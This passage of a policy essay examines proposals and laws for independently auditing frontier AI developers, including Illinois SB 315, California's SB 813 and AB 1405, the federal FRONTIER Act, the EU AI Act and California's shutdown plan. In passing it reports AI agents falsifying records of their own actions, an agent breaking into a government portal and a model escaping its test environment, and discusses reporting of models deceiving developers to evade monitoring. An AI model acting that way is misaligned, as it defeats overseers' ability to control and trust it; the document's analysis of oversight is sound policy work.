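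*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power. It would set the test scores above which a model counted as a frontier model, and developers would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, whether American or foreign, open or closed.

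At first, the body would write its tests in consultation with the developers. Hassabis wants it to write its own secret tests eventually, and suggests that it could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. That would be a remarkable power for an organisation that depended on those developers for funding. His essay does not say who would appoint the board.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much fee income. An AI body would have only a few members and could less easily afford to lose one. FINRA's record is also mixed. In 2009, a committee appointed by its board reported that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, but had failed to uncover his $7 billion fraud. The SEC, a government regulator, did no better with Bernard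 Madoff, missing his larger fraud despite repeated tips.

Demis Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed AI watchdog running by the end of the year and that the administration had responded very positively (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. By early October, however, Bessent was urging the industry to police itself (The Straits Times, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*). The voluntary White House accord of 29 September also leaves companies to meet regularly and set safety standards (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). A federal task force has until about February 2027 to report on what the government's responsibilities should be.

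### A public commission

An initiative proposed for California's November 2026 ballot offered a much stronger design. Alexander Oldham filed it on 1 December 2025 to create a California AI Safety Commission (Ballotpedia, 2025). Officials numbered it 25-0034 and cleared it for signature collection in February 2026, but it did not reach the ballot (Ballotpedia, *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*).

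The commission would have had seven appointed members with expertise in subjects such as AI safety, technology or corporate governance. The state's fiscal adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office, summarised its powers in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026). Large frontier developers working in California would have had to submit plans for preventing harm, obtain a certificate every year and give notice before making their systems more capable. The commission could have delayed such an upgrade in limited circumstances and issued emergency orders to prevent an imminent catastrophe. It could also have investigated companies and certified independent evaluators.

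Fines could have reached 20 per cent of a company's revenue from California for some violations, and executives could have faced prison for wilful ones. In the earlier example of a postponed launch, a fine would have to exceed $2.85 billion to make the firm wait. Even if the firm were certain to pay the maximum, it would need more than $14.25 billion of Californian revenue for the fine to be that large. The power to delay an expansion would therefore matter more than the fines.

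The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Developers would have paid registration fees and an annual levy of up to 0.5 per cent of their Californian revenue, or in some cases a charge based on their research spending there. At the full rate, $8 billion of revenue would bring in $40 million. But an order that reduced developers' sales could also have reduced the commission's income. This is a milder form of the conflict at the Minerals Management Service.

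The commission would also have had a very broad job. Developers' plans had to cover job losses as well as safety, so the same seven people would have judged both a model's effect on employment and its ability to escape from a test. The fiscal adviser noted that companies might respond by changing where they invested. But because the commission was a state body, its members would not have answered to the president, unlike the heads of nearly every federal agency since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

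| Design | Who chooses the overseers | Who pays | Who can stop a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government licenses several; each developer picks one | Developers, through fees | The private regulator, if government gives it the power |
| Private governance | Government authorises several; developers may join one | Usually developers | Nobody; without a certificate, a developer lacks protection from some lawsuits |
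| FINRA-style body | Left open, though the board would include independent experts | Mostly industry | Nobody at first; later the body, for models that fail its tests |
| California commission | Public appointment of seven qualified members | Developers, through compulsory fees and a levy | The commission, by delaying an expansion or issuing an emergency order |

### When competition raises standards

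Both private schemes would let developers choose between competing overseers. Hadfield and Clark intend private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, with the licence guaranteeing quality. This works only if the government can measure quality. In the earlier example of a $2 million audit, an auditor that skipped the $1.2 million of proper tests could charge $1 million less than an honest rival and still make a larger profit. If the government could not tell the two apart, competition would drive the honest one out of business.

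Competition can also reward quality when clients want credible audits. In *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share*, Aobdia and Shroff (2017) found that foreign auditors gained 4 to 6 per cent in market share after the PCAOB published its inspection reports on them. Some companies evidently wanted an auditor that investors would trust. AI developers that sell to banks and hospitals might also want a trusted auditor, although a developer with something to hide would not.

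How the government pays auditors matters too. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which each auditor chooses whether to invest in good methods, and developers see that choice before deciding how careful to be. Over time, both groups tend to copy whatever has been profitable for others.

Bova and colleagues found that it does not work to pay auditors a bounty for each careless developer they catch, because developers behave well when a good auditor is watching. The auditor then has nobody to catch and cannot recover the cost of its methods, so it stops investing in them and the developers become careless again. Bova and colleagues instead recommend a "vigilant incentive", which pays every auditor but takes the money back from one that misses unsafe behaviour.

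In the paper's main example, good methods cost an auditor 1 unit and the government's payment is 1.2 units. A good auditor has a 60 per cent chance of catching a careless developer, and a poor one has no chance. These figures give the following profits.

| Developers' behaviour | Auditor | Profit with a bounty | Profit with a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if the auditor is good | Good | −1 | 0.2 |
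| Careful only if the auditor is good | Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Always careless | Good | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| Always careless | Poor | 0 | 0 |

With the vigilant incentive, a good auditor does better than a poor one as long as developers respond to it. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good methods. If poor auditors caught half of the careless developers, they would sometimes keep the money, so the payment would have to be at least a third higher than that cost.

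The last two rows show how the market can get stuck with careless developers and poor auditing methods. If developers are careless no matter what the auditor does, even a good auditor misses many of them and loses the payment. The government would have to pay about 2.8 units to make good methods worthwhile for auditors. But in the model, payments that large also lead auditors to slow companies down when the risk is low enough that society would prefer speed.

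Bova and colleagues also compared private auditors with a government regulator that was equally good at catching careless developers. The government reduced risk more, but it also slowed companies more often when the risk was low. Private auditors struck a better balance overall because they gave up strict checks where these did not pay. This argument for private auditing is weaker when an accident could do enormous damage to outsiders, because unnecessary delays matter less by comparison.

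The frontier AI industry may also be too small for such a market. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. In the journal version, Bova and colleagues (2024) report that cutting the auditors to 10 made no difference, but that cutting the AI companies to about 10 weakened the benefits. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. If six developers of equal size were split evenly among three private regulators, a regulator would lose half its income when one client left.

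A vigilant incentive also requires the government to find out what the auditors missed. It would need incident reports, repeat tests and people who understand the models, so even with a market of private auditors, it would still have to pay to build its own expertise. In an industry this small, a public body with that expertise could assign the auditors itself. They would still compete, but for the body's approval, and it could give more work to those whose findings held up best when a second team repeated their tests.

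## What do the laws passed or proposed by the end of 2026 require?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but only Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor, starting in 2028. The European Union can appoint its own experts to test a model and order a company to take a dangerous one off its market. A bill in the US Congress would license auditors and let the government suspend models, but it had not reached a vote in either chamber by early December.

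### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they must disclose | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, a report on each new model, critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Auditors' methods, qualifications and conflicts of interest | SB 813 on 1 January 2027; ban on unregistered auditors on 1 January 2029 |
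| New York RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, but incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with audits only for the very largest | Safety framework, model reports, critical incidents | Not yet law |
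| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies selling models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in the EU | Detailed safety reports and serious incidents, mostly to regulators | Duties in August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 |

| Rule | Compulsory audit | Who picks the auditor | Who can stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Nobody | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
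| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | Nobody | Auditor loses its approval or registration |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Nobody | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes | The developer, from licensed bodies | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | $1 million per violation per day; more for defying an emergency order |
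| EU AI Act and code of practice | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | The developer; regulators can also appoint experts | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the earlier example of a postponed launch, the firm would wait only if the expected fine exceeded $2.85 billion. Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat violation is about a thousandth of that, and the European maximum would reach it only for a company with at least $95 billion in yearly revenue. The state fines may still be large enough to make a company publish a document or hire an auditor, since neither costs much. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, about the same as Illinois's fine for a first violation.

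### Which models count

All three state laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The European Union presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" at a tenth of that threshold, and regulators can also apply that label to models trained with less computing power. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* points out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer has its offices.

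The state threshold already looks too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company that has trained one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework, but the framework and the model reports need to cover only models above it. One of the best models in the world could therefore be exempt from the state laws but covered by the European one.

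The state laws also cover only catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, this means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An incident counts only if the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

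### Turning promises into duties

SB 53 requires each large developer to write the kind of framework that developers used to publish voluntarily, follow it, and avoid false or misleading statements about its compliance. The law leaves the framework's content mostly to the company. According to Ziosi, this is because AI changes so fast that detailed rules might lock in bad policies, while waiting to regulate could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later.

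A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. xAI changed its framework in August 2025 without a clear explanation. The law would have required xAI to justify those changes but would not have stopped them. The law also allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause in February 2026, as long as it explained why.

California and New York also require large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as a commitment that the company words itself, not a duty to have an audit. A developer that makes little use of outside evaluators can presumably comply by saying so.

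New York has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. It has opened registration for them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition is narrow. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes California's bar for reporting as high. The Illinois law, which closely copies California's, lists four kinds of incident. Three require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

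Most of the break-ins of 2026 would not meet the definition, because they are not reported to have injured anyone or caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face might fall under the fourth heading, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that small falsifications did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. An OpenAI agent's break-in to Australia's Medicare portal would be even harder to fit into the definition.

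The developer in the server example would probably not have to report its two escapes in fifty runs either. It would have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The summary might mention the escapes, but it could arrive long after the launch.

The European code of practice has a wider definition and shorter deadlines. A company that signs it has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

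### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The lead auditor must sign a report describing the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, any material breaches of the law and the quality of the developer's internal controls.

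The law mainly requires a developer to write a framework and follow it, so the auditor mostly checks compliance with the developer's own rules. In the server example, the auditor would check whether the company handled the two escapes as it had said it would in its framework. If the company had written only that executives "may consider" a delay, they could launch on time and still comply.

The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. It doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year, so the honest auditor in the earlier inequality still risks losing future fees. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting alliance like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

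State officials will see less than the auditor does. The developer has 30 days to publish the report and send it to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and it may first remove trade secrets and security details. Officials can ask for access, but the developer may still redact material. However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to receive some.

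Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by suing for the fines, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Even if an auditor reports that a model is badly controlled, no official can use the law to take it out of service.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and, on the day the state's House passed it, released a new governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements. This is some evidence that a few large states can set a national standard without Congress, at least where the standard places little burden on a leading developer.

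### California's approved auditors

California instead regulated auditors before it required anyone to hire them. Under the original version of SB 813, private bodies approved by the attorney general would certify AI models, and courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. The state's Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members often sue businesses, both opposed it.

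Legislators removed the presumption. They also added a state commission on AI safety and later dropped it, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. The Government Operations Agency will approve auditors with proven expertise as IVOs and can suspend or remove them, but developers don't have to hire one.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), still gives developers some legal benefit. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. Lawyers writing for Mondaq think courts may count an audit in the developer's favour, though they find the phrase unclear. An audit could also help the victim, because it would be strong evidence of carelessness if the company had ignored the auditor's warning about the fault.

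AB 1405, which Newsom signed at the same time, creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only those on it may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years and may not review their own earlier work. They also may not take a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Without the extension, an auditor can give a company a lenient audit and start working there as soon as it ends.

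Newsom brought both deadlines forward on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* requires the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, about eight months before the statutory deadline, and to set up the register by 1 December 2027, about thirteen months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature". Its witness told legislators that AI auditing had no objective standards, so a register would make work of uneven quality look official and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. AI auditing does lack objective standards, as Anthropic has acknowledged. But a register gives people somewhere to report a bad auditor, and SB 813 requires the agency to convene AI engineers and safety experts to identify standards. The risk is greatest if customers start to trust registered auditors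 before those standards exist.

Two other states have begun on a smaller scale. Connecticut has chosen to run a pilot, and Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition says it expects Virginia's legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### New York City's earlier experiment

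New York City has required audits of AI hiring software since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to score or screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.6 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

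For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when software substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has concluded that the law does not apply. An employer whose audit shows a poor result also has a reason not to publish it, because it could help a rejected applicant sue.

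The city did little to check whether companies complied. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, and three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

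Fines start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that broke the law on 250 working days could owe about $374,000, so the fines were not the main weakness. But if the employer had only a 1 per cent chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be $3,740, probably less than the cost of an audit.

### Weaknesses that the new laws repeat

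Illinois repeats two of the city's mistakes. Its law sets no limit on the risk a model may pose, so the auditor can only apply the company's own framework. The company also chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. California's two laws don't require an audit, and they too let the developer choose the auditor.

Illinois should find it much easier than New York City to identify companies that skip the audit. New York City has thousands of employers whose software is hidden from view, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most of them are well known. Large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the state, so an official could check in an afternoon which of them had published an audit. A company could still claim that its models fall below the computing threshold, which outsiders cannot easily verify.

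A bad audit will be harder to detect than a missing one. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges repeated part of the auditors' work, but Illinois's audit rules don't provide for a second team to do this. California will let the public report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency may then investigate. Like New York City's system, this relies on complaints, but the people most likely to notice a poor AI audit work for the developer or the auditor. AB 1405 may help by forbidding auditors to retaliate against whistleblowers.

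### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require more of an auditor. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. The Commerce Department would license IVOs, and the largest developers would have to undergo continuing assessment by one. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the threshold for these "very large" developers as $5 billion in revenue.

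The IVO would have to decide whether the company's precautions keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In the server example, it would have to judge whether the company's procedure was good enough for a model that sometimes escapes, as well as whether the company had followed it.

Fathom praises the bill for letting competing IVOs improve their methods and letting the government withdraw an IVO's licence when its work fails in practice. This is close to a regulatory market and shares its weakness that some disasters are too rare to reveal which auditors are poor. Developers would also choose their own IVO from those licensed.

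The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The Commerce Department, which stopped Fable under export rules, would then have a clear legal basis for such orders. PolicyRisk reports civil penalties of up to $10 million, and possible criminal charges, for defying one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million a day for other violations. A year-long violation could therefore cost $365 million, far more than under any of the state laws but well below the $2.85 billion in the earlier example.

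OpenAI supports the compulsory audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. The bill's effect on state laws is the most disputed issue. According to Trahan's office, the bill as introduced would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Illinois's audits might then never have begun. A single federal rule would spare developers from complying with several different ones, but states could not strengthen it if it were weak.

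Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, which changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

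Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, so Trahan will probably have to reintroduce hers. The new House majority of at least 259 can pass it, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber. President Trump endorsed voluntary audits in September, but he has not said he would sign a law requiring them.

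### What Europe can order

The European Union already has most of the powers that Trahan wants. Its AI Act requires companies to test models that pose a systemic risk, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises them. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also obtain access to the model through its public interface or at a deeper level, including its source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

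The Act leaves the details of how to test a model to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. A company may sign the code or show another way that it obeys the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

Signatories must test their models for systemic risks and have qualified outside evaluators test them too. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and couldn't find one. The second exception is understandable because so few organisations can do the work, but it gives companies little reason to help create more of them.

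The developer picks these evaluators, as in Illinois, but the AI Office can send in its own experts if it doubts the results. That power would have helped in New York City, where nobody regularly checked the audits. The power's value will depend on how many experts the office has and how often it uses them.

Europeans may learn less about developers' safety practices than Americans do. A signatory sends its full framework and model reports to the AI Office, but must publish summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The law applies to models that companies place on the European market, so an American developer could avoid most of these rules by using a more capable model only internally.

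### California's November plan

California's plan, released on 18 November 2026, goes further than any of the American laws. In a September order, Newsom had asked whether the state should put IVOs inside frontier developers and require a "kill switch", an idea from a bill he vetoed in 2024. He also asked for a definition of reportable incidents that would cover the recent break-ins. The Government Operations Agency wrote the plan in response, titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who had helped to devise regulatory markets.

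California would set minimum safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license the independent verification organizations (IVOs) and could revoke their licences. The IVOs would send regulators unredacted findings, which Illinois does not require. Companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident.

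The Californian report firmly recommends licensing, but it recommends only that legislators consider assigning auditors instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reports. Assignment was one of the four changes that made auditors more honest in Gujarat.

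A California proposal would let state officials order a company to shut down a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the company could then challenge it in court, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the mildest measure that would work, lift the order when the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. Anthropic had no such protections when the federal government restricted Fable.

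Developers would have to work with their cloud providers to prepare for a shutdown and let independent bodies test the arrangements. California could also limit the use of AI to build more capable AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to this work. METR saw some information of this kind at Anthropic but could not publish much of it.

### Objections to the plan

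The Chamber of Commerce's complaint about AB 1405 is stronger here. An auditor without agreed standards can do limited harm while audits are voluntary, but an arbitrary judgement could be very expensive for a company that must satisfy the auditor to stay in business. The report proposes that the state write the standards, drawing on national and international ones, and that IVOs turn them into tests. That work has barely begun, so a sensible legislature would wait until it is further along before making the audits compulsory.

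A shutdown order also can't reach every copy of a model. According to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that it would be hard to stop a model already running on independent outside servers.

California's officials may also lack the knowledge to use the power well, since they have no foreign intelligence service. An order against a Californian company could cut off users worldwide. A quick court hearing limits the damage from a mistaken order, but a judge would need technical help to decide whether the evidence was compelling.

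Experts without ties to the industry will also be hard to find. Three people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge but also create the conflicts of interest that AB 1405 tries to control.

Other critics may find the plan too narrow. CalMatters notes that it deals only with catastrophic risk, leaving out discrimination, job losses and harm to children. The plan's co-authors reply that other harms will be easier to test for once there is a system of qualified auditors. Local Law 144 is a reason for caution, because its audits achieved little even though discrimination in hiring is much easier to measure than catastrophic risk.

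The report's recommendations bind no one until legislators act. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Newsom, promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His statement, as quoted by CalMatters, did not mention compulsory audits. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation, but did not commit itself to every proposal. The Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers.
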